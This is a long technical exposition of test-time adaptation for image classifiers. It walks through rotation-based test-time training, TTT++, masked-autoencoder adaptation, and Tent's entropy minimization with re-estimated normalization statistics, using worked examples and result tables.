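Image classifiers have no following text to learn from, so Sun and colleagues used rotation prediction as a side task. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicted the angle. Earlier research had found that networks trained on this task learn useful features of objects. Recognizing that a picture of a dog is upside down, for instance, requires some representation of legs, heads and ground.

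### One trunk and two branches

The network is Y-shaped. Every image passes through a trunk of lower layers, with weights $\theta_e$, which feeds two branches. The main branch, with weights $\theta_m$, predicts the object class, and the side branch, with weights $\theta_s$, predicts the angle. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used a 26-layer network with three groups of layers, the first two of which form the trunk. The branches have the same design except for the last layer, which has ten outputs in the main branch and four in the side branch.

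Training minimizes the sum of the two losses over the $n$ labelled training images:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ l_m(x_i, y_i; \theta_m, \theta_e) + l_s(x_i; \theta_s, \theta_e) \Big]$$

The main loss $l_m$ depends on the human label $y_i$, while the side loss $l_s$ needs only the image, because the program sets the rotation angle that serves as the label. Other researchers had already shown that joint training on both losses makes a classifier more robust even if its weights stay fixed at test time. Sun and colleagues therefore compared their method with two frozen networks, one trained on object recognition alone and one trained on both tasks.

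During testing only the side loss is available. Each gradient step lowers it by changing the trunk:

$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_e}\, l_s(x; \theta_s, \theta_e)$$

The main branch keeps its trained weights and classifies the image from the features that the changed trunk now produces. The standard version, which is episodic, treats each test image as follows:

1. Start from the jointly trained weights.
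2. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, and rotate them.
3. Take one gradient step on the rotation loss, with a learning rate of 0.001.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten gradient steps, with fresh copies each time.
5. Classify the image with the updated trunk, then discard the update.

The online version takes only one such step per image and keeps the change.

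Both versions are slow. Sun and colleagues gave the computation, relative to ordinary classification, as twice the batch size times the number of steps, so ten steps on batches of 32 copies would take 640 times as much. They suggested updating only on images with a high rotation loss, but had not tested this thoroughly. About 80% of the test images fell below their threshold, and the remaining 20% contained most of the wrong predictions.

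### Why the network uses group normalization

Batch normalization works poorly in test-time training because each batch contains only copies of one image. Sun and colleagues replaced it with group normalization, which computes statistics for each image separately, over groups of channels.

The choice of normalization layer had a large effect. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the unadapted network with batch normalization misclassified 46.5% of images, averaged over the 15 corruptions. With group normalization it misclassified 34.6%, although its error on clean images was a percentage point higher. The standard version of test-time training reduced the batch-normalized network's error to 35.9%, provided it updated only on images with a large rotation loss. Ten gradient steps per image therefore reduced the error slightly less than switching to group normalization did with frozen weights.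 The online version did not work at all with batch normalization, which Sun and colleagues attributed to the inaccurate statistics doing more damage over thousands of steps.

### Results on corrupted images

All the following results are for networks with group normalization. The table gives the percentage of severity-5 CIFAR-10-C images that each network misclassified.

| Corruption | Unadapted | Joint training, fixed weights | Standard version | Online version |
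|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| Shot noise | 47.2 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 22.6 |
| Impulse noise | 56.1 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 30.6 |
| Defocus blur | 23.7 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Glass blur | 51.7 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 34.4 |
| Motion blur | 24.3 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 18.3 |
| Zoom blur | 26.3 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 17.1 |
| Snow | 25.6 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Frost | 34.4 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
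| Fog | 28.1 | 27.5 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Brightness | 13.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| Contrast | 25.0 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 15.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 27.4 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Pixelation | 55.8 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 18.1 |
| JPEG compression | 29.8 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| Average | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 20.4 |
| Clean test images | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

Joint training lowered the average error by 1.3 points but made four corruptions slightly worse. The ten gradient steps lowered the average by another 2.3 points and helped on every corruption. Keeping the changes from one image to the next gave by far the largest gain, over 10 points more. A single image apparently contains little usable information about its corruption, far less than thousands of images with the same corruption.

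The ordering was the same on the other test sets, though the gaps varied in size. Sun and colleagues used their ImageNet network to classify VID-Robust, a set of frames from short videos.

| Error (%) | Unadapted | Joint training, fixed weights | Standard version | Online version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5, average | 86.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 66.3 |
| VID-Robust | 37.3 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
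| CIFAR-10.1 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 | not reported |

On CIFAR-10.1, the second CIFAR-10 test set, joint training reduced error by 0.7 percentage points and updating reduced it by another 0.8, or 14 and 16 of the 2,000 images. Differences this small could partly be chance. Error on the original CIFAR-10 test set also fell, from 8.9% to 7.9%, so the gap between the two sets narrowed only from 8.5 points to 8.0. Sun and colleagues called the gain small relative to the drop in performance, but noted that nobody had previously improved an existing model on this test set.

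### Learning over a long stream

On ImageNet-C, the online version processed a stream of 50,000 images with the same corruption. Sun and colleagues plotted its accuracy as an average over a sliding window of 100 images. For the corruptions in the plot, accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 images and was still rising at the end, so the figures for whole streams understate how well the network did by then. On fog, accuracy over the whole stream was 47.6%, compared with 17.0% for the jointly trained network with fixed weights. Glass blur was an exception, where the online version reached 6.6%, the same as the unadapted network, and more data did not seem to help. On clean images, accuracy showed no visible trend.

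These streams suited the method because Sun and colleagues shuffled the test set and each stream contained a single corruption at a single severity. Small or mixed batches, which later papers tested for several adaptation methods, are harder. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues did relax the fixed severity, steadily increasing the standard deviation of the noise from the lowest level to the highest over the stream. Every method made more mistakes as the noise grew, but the online version's error rose more slowly than that of the jointly trained network. This held for all three noise types. A gradual change is a plausible model of dusk or of a lens getting dirty, but the experiment did not cover sudden changes.

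*Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) pointed out that Sun and colleagues drew each image in their stream independently from one distribution. In a video, neighbouring frames resemble each other, so a model can gain from adapting to what it has just seen. Online test-time training significantly improved predictions on three video datasets, for tasks such as outlining every object in a frame.

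### The claim that forgetting does no harm

A model that keeps its changes moves away from the training distribution. Sun and colleagues argued that in their setting this is harmless and might even be useful. They compared the online version with a domain adaptation method that used the same rotation task but had the whole unlabelled test set in advance, so they regarded that method as an upper limit. Yet the online version made fewer errors on clean images and on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except impulse noise and contrast. Their explanation was that the domain adaptation method has to find features that work for both distributions, whereas the online version only has to fit the current one and can forget the training distribution.

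They gave further reasons in a discussion of continual learning, which studies how to learn new tasks without losing old ones. The model has already classified the past test images and no longer needs them. If one came up again, the model would train on it as it does on any other. The original training had also included both tasks, so they expected forgetting the training set to have minimal effect.

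All of this holds only as long as the stream does not return to the old conditions. Sun and colleagues did not test a network on clean images after it had adapted to 50,000 foggy ones, which is how later work measures forgetting. Their 8.2% error on clean images comes from a stream of only clean images, so it does not measure forgetting. Lazaridou and colleagues ran such a test on their language model, and the updated model did worse on older text. For a camera in changing weather, the comparison with domain adaptation supports the claim during the fog but does not show how well the network would work after the fog clears.

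### When the two gradients agree

Why should practice in recognizing rotations help to recognize dogs? Sun and colleagues answered with a toy model that is small enough to work out by hand. A linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a shared matrix $A$, which plays the part of the trunk. The main branch then predicts $v^\top A x$ and the side branch $w^\top A x$. Both losses are half the squared error, and the test-time step changes only $A$:

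$$A' = A + \eta \,(y_2 - w^\top A x)\, w x^\top$$

Here the side target $y_2$ is known, but the main target $y_1$ is not. Suppose the input is $x = 1$, the two features are $A = (1, 0)$ and the main branch is $v = (1, 1)$, so the network predicts 1. If the correct answer is $y_1 = 2$, the main loss is 0.5. Suppose also that the side target is $y_2 = 1.5$ and the learning rate is 0.2.

With the side branch $w = (1, 0.5)$, the side prediction is also 1, which is 0.5 too low. The step adds $0.2 \times 0.5 \times (1, 0.5)$ to the features, which become $(1.1, 0.05)$. The main prediction rises to 1.15 and the main loss falls from 0.5 to 0.361, although the update never used the main task's correct answer.

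With $w = (1, -2)$, the side prediction and its error start out the same as before, but the update changes the features to $(1.1, -0.2)$. The side prediction becomes exactly 1.5, so the side loss falls to zero, but the main prediction falls to 0.9 and the main loss rises to 0.605.

The difference comes from the gradients with respect to the features. The main loss has gradient $(-1, -1)$ in both cases, while the side loss has gradient $(-0.5, -0.25)$ in the first case and $(-0.5, 1)$ in the second. The inner product of the two gradients, the sum of their elementwise products, is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. It is 0.75 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

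Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to other models. It assumes that the main loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate $\beta$, and that neither gradient is longer than some number $G$. If on a given test input the inner product of the two gradients exceeds a positive number $\epsilon$,

$$\langle \nabla l_m(x, y; \theta), \nabla l_s(x; \theta) \rangle > \epsilon,$$

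then one step on the side loss with learning rate $\eta = \epsilon / (\beta G^2)$ strictly lowers the main loss. Smoothness bounds the main loss after the step:

$$l_m(\theta - \eta \nabla l_s) \le l_m(\theta) - \eta \langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle + \frac{\eta^2 \beta}{2} \lVert \nabla l_s \rVert^2$$

The second term on the right is the gain from agreement between the gradients, and it is larger than $\epsilon^2/(\beta G^2)$. The last term accounts for the step's finite size and is at most half that amount, so the loss falls. The guarantee can fail if the step is too large. In the toy model's first case, a learning rate of 1.33 reduces the main loss to zero, and any rate above 2.67 leaves it higher than before the step.

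Deep networks are not convex, so Sun and colleagues tested the idea empirically. For each of 75 test sets (15 corruptions at five severities), they computed the average inner product of the two gradients in the trunk and compared it with the improvement in test error. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version of the method and 0.89 for the online version.

Computing the main gradient requires the correct label, however, so the inner product can explain why the method worked on a test set, but users cannot use it to predict failures beforehand. Two of the original researchers co-wrote a later paper on masked images, described below, that calls this theory "intuitive but shallow" because it shifts the question to finding a side task with suitable gradients and gives no example of one.

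### Images for which rotation is a poor question

Sun and colleagues found one such failure themselves. They took the seven classes of VID-Robust that also occur in CIFAR-10, shrank the frames and ran the CIFAR-10 network on them. Compared with joint training, the standard version raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, so the network could solve the side task of predicting the rotation from the margins alone. When an airplane is surrounded by sky, even a person often cannot tell which way up the picture should be.

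*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes a similar case with a picture of a cat under heavy Gaussian noise. The network grew steadily more confident, correctly, that the picture showed a cat, but it assigned a very low probability to the true rotation of 0 degrees and favoured 270. It did not have this problem with a picture of a ship, which had many clear edges. A training step on the cat picture would have corrected an error that had little to do with recognizing cats.

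Joint training with a side task can help a network even when updating on that task alone at test time hurts it, and replacing rotation with a stronger side task does not automatically solve this problem. *MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) trained a similar 26-layer network with BYOL, a task in which the network learns to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of one image. Joint training alone reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 66.7% for the rotation network, though stronger image alterations during training may account for part of the difference. Updating on each test image then lowered the average to 73.5%. It reduced accuracy on 9 of the 15 corruptions, and taking ten steps instead of one made the results worse.

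Bartler and colleagues responded by including the test-time step in training. For each training batch, their method, a form of meta-learning (learning to learn), takes a gradient step on the side task and then adjusts the starting weights so that the classification after the step is correct. In testing, a single step raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.6%. The jointly trained network with fixed weights reached 74.0% with the same image alterations, so the net advantage was 1.6 points.

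### Overfitting the side task

Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) argued in *TTT++* that under large distribution shifts, test-time training fails as it did in the earlier toy model, solving the side task at the main task's expense, even when the two tasks are closely related. They demonstrated this on a standard toy problem with points in the shape of two interlocking half-moons. The main task is to tell which moon a point belongs to, and the side task is to tell which side of a line between the moons it lies on. A small network learned both with over 99% accuracy. They then moved and rotated all the points in 150 different ways. Test-time training worked well after mild changes, but its benefit disappeared quickly as the changes grew. In one severe case, the original method pushed the boundary between the classes further from where it should have been.

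Their diagnosis was that nothing holds the trunk's features in place. The side loss only requires that the side branch can read its answer from them, and after a large shift the trunk can achieve this by moving the features to a region where the main branch has never worked. Liu and colleagues therefore stored the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features on the training data. (The covariance matrix records how much each pair of features varies together.) During testing they added a penalty for any departure from these values:

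$$L_f = \lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \Sigma - \Sigma' \rVert_F^2$$

The primed quantities come from the current test images, and the second term is the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. They applied the penalty to the outputs of both the trunk and the side branch. In the half-moon example where the original method had failed, accuracy rose from 50% to 93%. Estimating the mean and covariance reliably takes at least a few images per class, so for data with many classes the method also keeps the features of recent batches in a queue.

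Liu and colleagues also asked how closely the side task must relate to the main one. Suppose the network trains on the side task for so long that its features retain nothing about an image beyond the side label $y_s$. If the features otherwise match those from training, accuracy on the main task is

$$\sum_{y_s} P(y_s) \sum_{y_m} P(y_m \mid y_s)^2$$

where $y_m$ is the main label. With two classes in each task and labels that agree 90% of the time, this gives $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If they agree only 60% of the time, it gives 0.52, barely better than guessing. The formula is bad news for rotation. A random angle is independent of what the picture shows, so with ten equally common classes the result is 10%, which is pure chance. Rotation training can only work if it stops long before it reaches this point, which the ten small steps of the standard version do.

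They replaced rotation with contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent two altered copies of the same image more similarly than it represents different images. The table shows error rates for 50-layer networks that adapted in batches of 256 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 29.1 | 12.1 |
| Recomputed batch-normalization statistics | 15.7 | 14.1 |
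| Entropy minimization | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Rotation training | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Feature alignment only | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Contrastive training only | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Contrastive training and alignment | 9.8 | 9.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimization beat rotation training, which was only 1.4 points better than recomputing the batch statistics, a method that takes no gradient step. On CIFAR-10.1, the methods that rely on batch statistics or the network's own confidence did worse than the unadapted network, while all the methods with a side task did better. The table lists only one unadapted network for both side tasks, so unlike the experiments of Sun and colleagues, it does not separate the effect of joint training from the effect of updating.

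Other researchers found the improvement less reliable. Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) reported in *CTA* that *TTT++* raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 66.0% to 81.5%, but lowered it on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness changes and elastic distortion, where the unadapted network was already good. They blamed conflicting gradients during both joint training and testing, so they trained a separate network on each task. They then aligned the features of the self-supervised network with those of the classifier, so that the classifier's last layer could work with either. The aligned network reached 87.4% with updating but at most 71.7% without it, so most of the gain came from learning during the test.

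### Reconstructing masked images

Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, returned to learning from one image at a time. They considered predicting rotation too easy for outdoor scenes, where the horizon reveals the angle, and too hard for frogs and lizards seen from above, which look equally plausible at any angle. They replaced it with the task of filling in hidden parts of the image. A masked autoencoder divides the image into small patches, often 196, and removes 75% of them at random. A large network, the encoder, processes the remaining patches, and a smaller one, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. Almost any image has structure that makes this task possible but not trivial.

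The network is still Y-shaped, with the encoder as the trunk and the decoder as the side branch, but it is trained differently. Gandelsman and colleagues took an encoder already trained on reconstruction, froze it and trained only the main branch to recognize objects. They found that the more usual procedure, which trains the encoder and main branch together on the labels, combines poorly with test-time training. The encoder develops features that serve only recognition, and the reconstruction updates then erase them. This forgetting happens within a few steps on a single image and harms the prediction that the update should improve. Sun and colleagues could regard forgetting as harmless partly because joint training had tied the two tasks together.

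For each test image, the method takes 20 gradient steps, each on 128 differently masked copies, then restores the trained weights. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.3%, with gains on all 15 corruptions. The standard version of rotation training had gained about 2 points on the same benchmark, though on a far smaller network. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-A, natural photographs that common classifiers get wrong (15.3% to 21.3%), and on ImageNet-R, drawings, cartoons and other renditions (31.3% to 38.9%). On yearbook portraits from different decades, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

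Gandelsman and colleagues tested their argument about rotation on five ImageNet classes that look much the same from any direction. They chose the classes by comparing a standard classifier's accuracy on upright images and on images turned by 90 degrees. Rotation training lowered accuracy on these classes, and reconstruction raised it.

It is hard to know how long to train on each image, since one unlabelled image offers no way to check whether a further step helps. With AdamW, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy rose and eventually fell, while with ordinary gradient descent it was still rising after 20 steps. The same problem arises when reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) reports that the model overfits the single test input unless training stops early.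 The researchers held back part of the measurement to decide when to stop. They also found that the method gained little or nothing if the side task had not been part of the original training.

The paper on masked autoencoders also offers a different theory, in which the fixed model and the test image each have a weakness. What the model learned from the training data is biased, because those data do not represent the new distribution. The test image does represent it, but a single image is a very noisy sample. In a linear model, Gandelsman and colleagues mixed the two sources:

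$$M(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\, \tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted test input, and the model predicts from the direction in which $M(\alpha)$ varies most. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the unadapted model, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model has forgotten its training data entirely. They proved that, under their assumptions, some $\alpha$ above zero gives a smaller expected error than $\alpha = 0$. The theorem does not give the best $\alpha$, and it covers only corruptions that rotate or mirror the input space. It suggests that some movement away from the training data helps, but that complete forgetting leaves the model dependent on one noisy example.

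### Later uses of the idea

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still recommends the 2020 method mainly when developers control the original training and can design a side task relevant to the main one. Many later methods are also called test-time training but don't have this requirement. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), for instance, traces its training loop back to Sun and colleagues, and related ideas later led to test-time training layers in language models.

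In *Learning from Another Angle*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the rotation task to multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. They show the model the image from a test question together with a rotated copy, train it for a few steps to state the direction and angle of the rotation in words, and then have it answer the question. This is test-time training in the looser sense, because it starts from an ordinary pretrained model. Their main argument for rotation is that the correct angle is always known, whereas rival methods train on the model's own answers and can reinforce its mistakes. The method improved every score in tests on four models, but the gains on four of the five benchmarks were only 0.1 to 2.0 points.

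## Entropy minimization and the Tent method

Entropy minimization trains a classifier to make more confident predictions, instead of training it on a side task. Tent (short for "test entropy"), by Wang and colleagues, uses the entropy of the model's predictions as its only training signal at test time. But most of Tent's improvement on the corrupted-image benchmarks comes from its other component, re-estimating the normalization statistics.

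### Why confidence can serve as a training signal

Entropy minimization comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2005), Grandvalet and Bengio noted that unlabelled examples carry no information about labels unless one assumes some relationship between the inputs and their classes. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so that the inputs form dense groups with few examples in between. The decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another, should then run through the sparse region. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so low entropy on the unlabelled inputs means that few of them lie there.

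Their training objective, which the classifier maximizes, adds this preference to the ordinary one:

$$C(\theta) = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)\big)$$

Grandvalet and Bengio chose the weight $\lambda$ on the entropy term by testing the classifier on held-out labelled examples. They also penalized abrupt changes in the classifier's output, because a boundary that twists between individual data points can produce low entropy without following any real gap in the data.

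In artificial problems with two classes, the entropy term lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had all the labels. The term helped most when the classes overlapped little. In another test, Grandvalet and Bengio drew the true boundary through the middle of each group of examples, so the assumption was false. Choosing $\lambda$ on held-back labels then gave a value close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained without the unlabelled data. Tent lacks this protection because it has no labelled examples for detecting when the entropy term does harm.

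Wang and colleagues justified relying on a model's confidence with results on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. Predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and average entropy rose with the severity of the corruption, as the loss did. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey, also reports a proof that entropy is the most suitable adaptation loss for a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class.

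### The push on a single prediction

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs and gives "cat" the probability $p$. Its log-odds are $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when it favours "cat" and negative when it favours "dog". With natural logarithms, the entropy is $H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so

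$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

A gradient step lowers the entropy by moving $z$ further from zero. At $p = 0.70$, $z$ is 0.847 and the gradient is $-0.178$. A step of size 1 therefore raises $z$ to 1.025 and $p$ to about 0.74. The formula does not include the correct label, so the step is the same whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

If the picture shows a cat, the step lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.44 bits. If it shows a dog, the loss rises from 1.74 to 1.92 bits. The step therefore improves the expected loss only if more than about 72% of the pictures given a 70% probability of being a cat are cats, so the classifier must be slightly underconfident. Under distribution shift, classifiers are more often overconfident. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* cites earlier findings that networks make wrong predictions with disproportionately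 high confidence on shifted data.

The size of the push depends strongly on $p$:

| Probability before the step | Push on the log-odds | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.178 | 0.74 |
| 0.82 | 0.224 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.99 |

The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82 and weakens above that. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* and considered it a weakness. Once most predictions are above 0.82, the less certain ones dominate the update, although the most certain ones are the most trustworthy.

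### Why Tent adapts on batches

In the example above, the step can only strengthen the answer the classifier already favours. Wang and colleagues noted that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give the most probable class a probability of 1. They avoided this by minimizing the entropy of a whole batch of predictions through weights shared by all the images.

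A classifier gives four pictures log-odds of −2, 0.1, 4 and 5 for cat over dog. The first two show dogs and the last two show cats, but some corruption has raised all the scores, so the classifier mistakes the dog at 0.1 for a cat. The only adaptable weight is a shift $b$ added to every score. A gradient step on the mean entropy moves $b$ by the average of the four pictures' contributions, which are −0.210, 0.025, 0.071 and 0.033. The contribution is small for the dog at 0.1 because the classifier is nearly undecided, and for the two cats because it is already confident. The dog at −2 outweighs the other three, so $b$ falls by 0.020.

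After five such steps the misclassified dog crosses to the correct side. With further steps $b$ settles at about −1.7, where the four scores are −3.7, −1.6, 2.3 and 3.3. The boundary now lies in the gap between the dogs and the cats, as expected from Grandvalet and Bengio's argument. Each picture's push only reinforced the classifier's existing answer for that picture, but the push from one picture also corrected the answer for another.

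Adapting on batches does not fully rule out the trivial solution. A classifier that gives the same confident answer to every image has zero entropy, and Tent can produce such a classifier in long runs.

### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

Tent's other component, which needs no loss, replaces the statistics used in batch normalization. These are ordinarily the mean and standard deviation of the training data, which are wrong for corrupted data. AdaBN had already replaced them in 2016 with statistics from the new data, but it assumed access to the whole test set. In 2020, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization* and Schneider, Rusak and colleagues' *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* independently tested this replacement on corrupted images.

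Schneider and colleagues took a standard 50-layer network that classified 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Re-estimating the statistics for each corruption and severity on all 50,000 images raised its accuracy to 50.7%. Batches of only 8 images still reached 48.6%. Statistics from so few images are unreliable, so for small batches they mixed them with the training statistics:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

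Here $\mu_s$ is the training mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean of the $n$ test images, and the training mean counts as much as $N$ test images. They mixed the variances in the same way. If fog has raised a channel's mean from 2 to 5, then with $N = 16$ a batch of 8 images gives a mixed mean of $(16 \times 2 + 8 \times 5)/24 = 3$, which corrects a third of the error. With no mixing, the method needs about 8 images to beat the unadapted network and reaches nearly its full benefit at 16 to 32.

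Re-estimating the normalization statistics on every test batch makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, but this dependence can be avoided. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization* computed the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches. The results were only marginally worse, so the benefit comes mainly from using statistics that match the corruption, and any sample of images with that corruption can supply them.

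The method fails when the test images share no common shift to correct. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It did not help on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult natural photographs, or on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by the original ImageNet procedure. On ImageNetV2, the other group measured a fall in accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Very large training sets also removed the advantage. Re-estimation made almost no difference on ImageNet-C for a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it raised the error for a larger network of the same kind.

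Schneider and colleagues concluded that corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on, but with shifted values that new statistics can correct. On ImageNet-A, the network has probably learned the wrong features, and rescaling them cannot help.

### Tent step by step

Tent combines the re-estimated statistics with a gradient step. It requires a trained classifier that outputs probabilities and contains normalization layers.

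1. Discard the training means and standard deviations, and freeze all weights except the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalization layers.
2. Pass a batch of test images through the network. Each normalization layer computes its mean and standard deviation from that batch.
3. Output the predictions, which are final.
4. Compute the mean entropy of the $n$ predictions, $L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)$, and its gradient with respect to the scales and shifts.
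5. Take one gradient step, and use the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025. For smaller images they used batches of 128 and a rate of 0.001. The procedure continues as long as images arrive.

Tent updates only scales and shifts for two reasons. First, it has no access to the training data, so the trained weights are the only record of what the network learned, and changing all of them risks losing it. Second, a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, and updating millions of them at once is too sensitive and too slow to do during testing. A scale or a shift can only strengthen, weaken or displace a feature that the network already computes.

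### How much the gradient step adds

The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. The ImageNet-C results are averages over all five severities, with online adaptation. The CIFAR results are for the highest severity, with offline adaptation. Wang and colleagues did not give an average for the unadapted network on ImageNet-C, so that entry comes from Schneider and colleagues, whose network also had 50 layers.

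| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 60.8 | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics alone | 49.9 | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Tent | 44.0 | 14.3 | 37.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new normalization statistics account for 23.5 points of the 26.5-point reduction in error, and the gradient step accounts for the other 3.0. On CIFAR-100-C, the gradient step contributes 5.3 of 29.9 points. Its share is largest on ImageNet-C, at 5.9 of about 17 points. The paper reports an 18% relative improvement over the statistics alone, but a fall in error from 49.9% to 44.0% is a 12% reduction.

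Updating the normalization statistics alone had already matched the best robust training method that uses no extra data, which trains the network on adversarially chosen noise and had an error of 50.2% on ImageNet-C. Combining that method with training on images in artificial styles lowered the error to 47.4%, still above Tent's 44.0%. Wang and colleagues found that Tent beat adversarial noise training on every type of corruption except noise, without raising the error on clean images.

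"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" also tests whether the method merely fits the particular images it adapts on. On CIFAR-100-C, adapting the network on corrupted training images instead of the test images reduced the test error from 37.3% to 34.2%, because the training set is larger. With equal numbers of images, the results differed by less than 0.1 points. The new scales and shifts therefore work for other images with the same corruption.

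Tent also helped on other tasks. One network learned to read digits from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data) and was tested on handwritten digits (the MNIST data). New statistics lowered its error from 18.2% to 15.7%, while one pass of Tent lowered it to 10.0% and a hundred passes to 6.5%. Another network learned to outline objects in scenes from a video game and was tested on real street photographs. Its overlap score, on which higher is better, rose from 28.8% to 31.4% with new statistics and to 35.8% with Tent. In this test Tent could adapt to one photograph at a time, because the network makes a prediction for every pixel and a single picture therefore supplies a large batch.

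Wang and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics brought a network's internal features on noisy images closer to its features on the same images without noise. Tent moved them further away, but closer to those of a network that had adapted with the correct labels. On most of the 75 versions of CIFAR-100-C, both entropy and loss fell, but the size of the fall in entropy predicted little about how much the loss improved. The rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22 (1 would mean identical rankings).

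### Which weights to update

Wang and colleagues also tested Tent with parts removed or replaced. Without new normalization statistics, Tent's error rose, and it sometimes did no better than updating the statistics alone. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but further steps undid the gain. Updating all the weights never beat the unadapted network, which supports their decision to update so few parameters.

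Updating only the scales and shifts is not always the best choice. On VisDA-C, where the network learns from computer-generated pictures and must recognize real objects, Tent lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while updating every layer except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%. Such a large difference between training and test images may need bigger changes to the features. Developers cannot tell from unlabelled data which choice worked better, so they would have to know in advance what kind of change in the data to expect.

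### Failures that Wang and colleagues reported

Tent's worst result came from the reverse of the digit task. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Joint training on labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled house numbers lowered it to 38.7%. Because the unadapted network was wrong on most house numbers, Tent mostly reinforced wrong predictions. In the task where Tent succeeded, the network was right more than 80% of the time before adapting.

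Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, whose images have no shared corruption that new statistics or scales could correct.

Wang and colleagues also listed Tent's need for batches as a limitation. In ordinary image classification, Tent cannot update on one image at a time, and they left open whether another general loss would make this possible.

### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling is closely related to entropy minimization. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on labelled and unlabelled images together. The network treated its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label, and recomputed these labels at every weight update. Lee gradually raised the weight of the unlabelled loss from zero, because a high weight disrupts training even on the labelled images. On handwritten digits with 600 labels, the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%.

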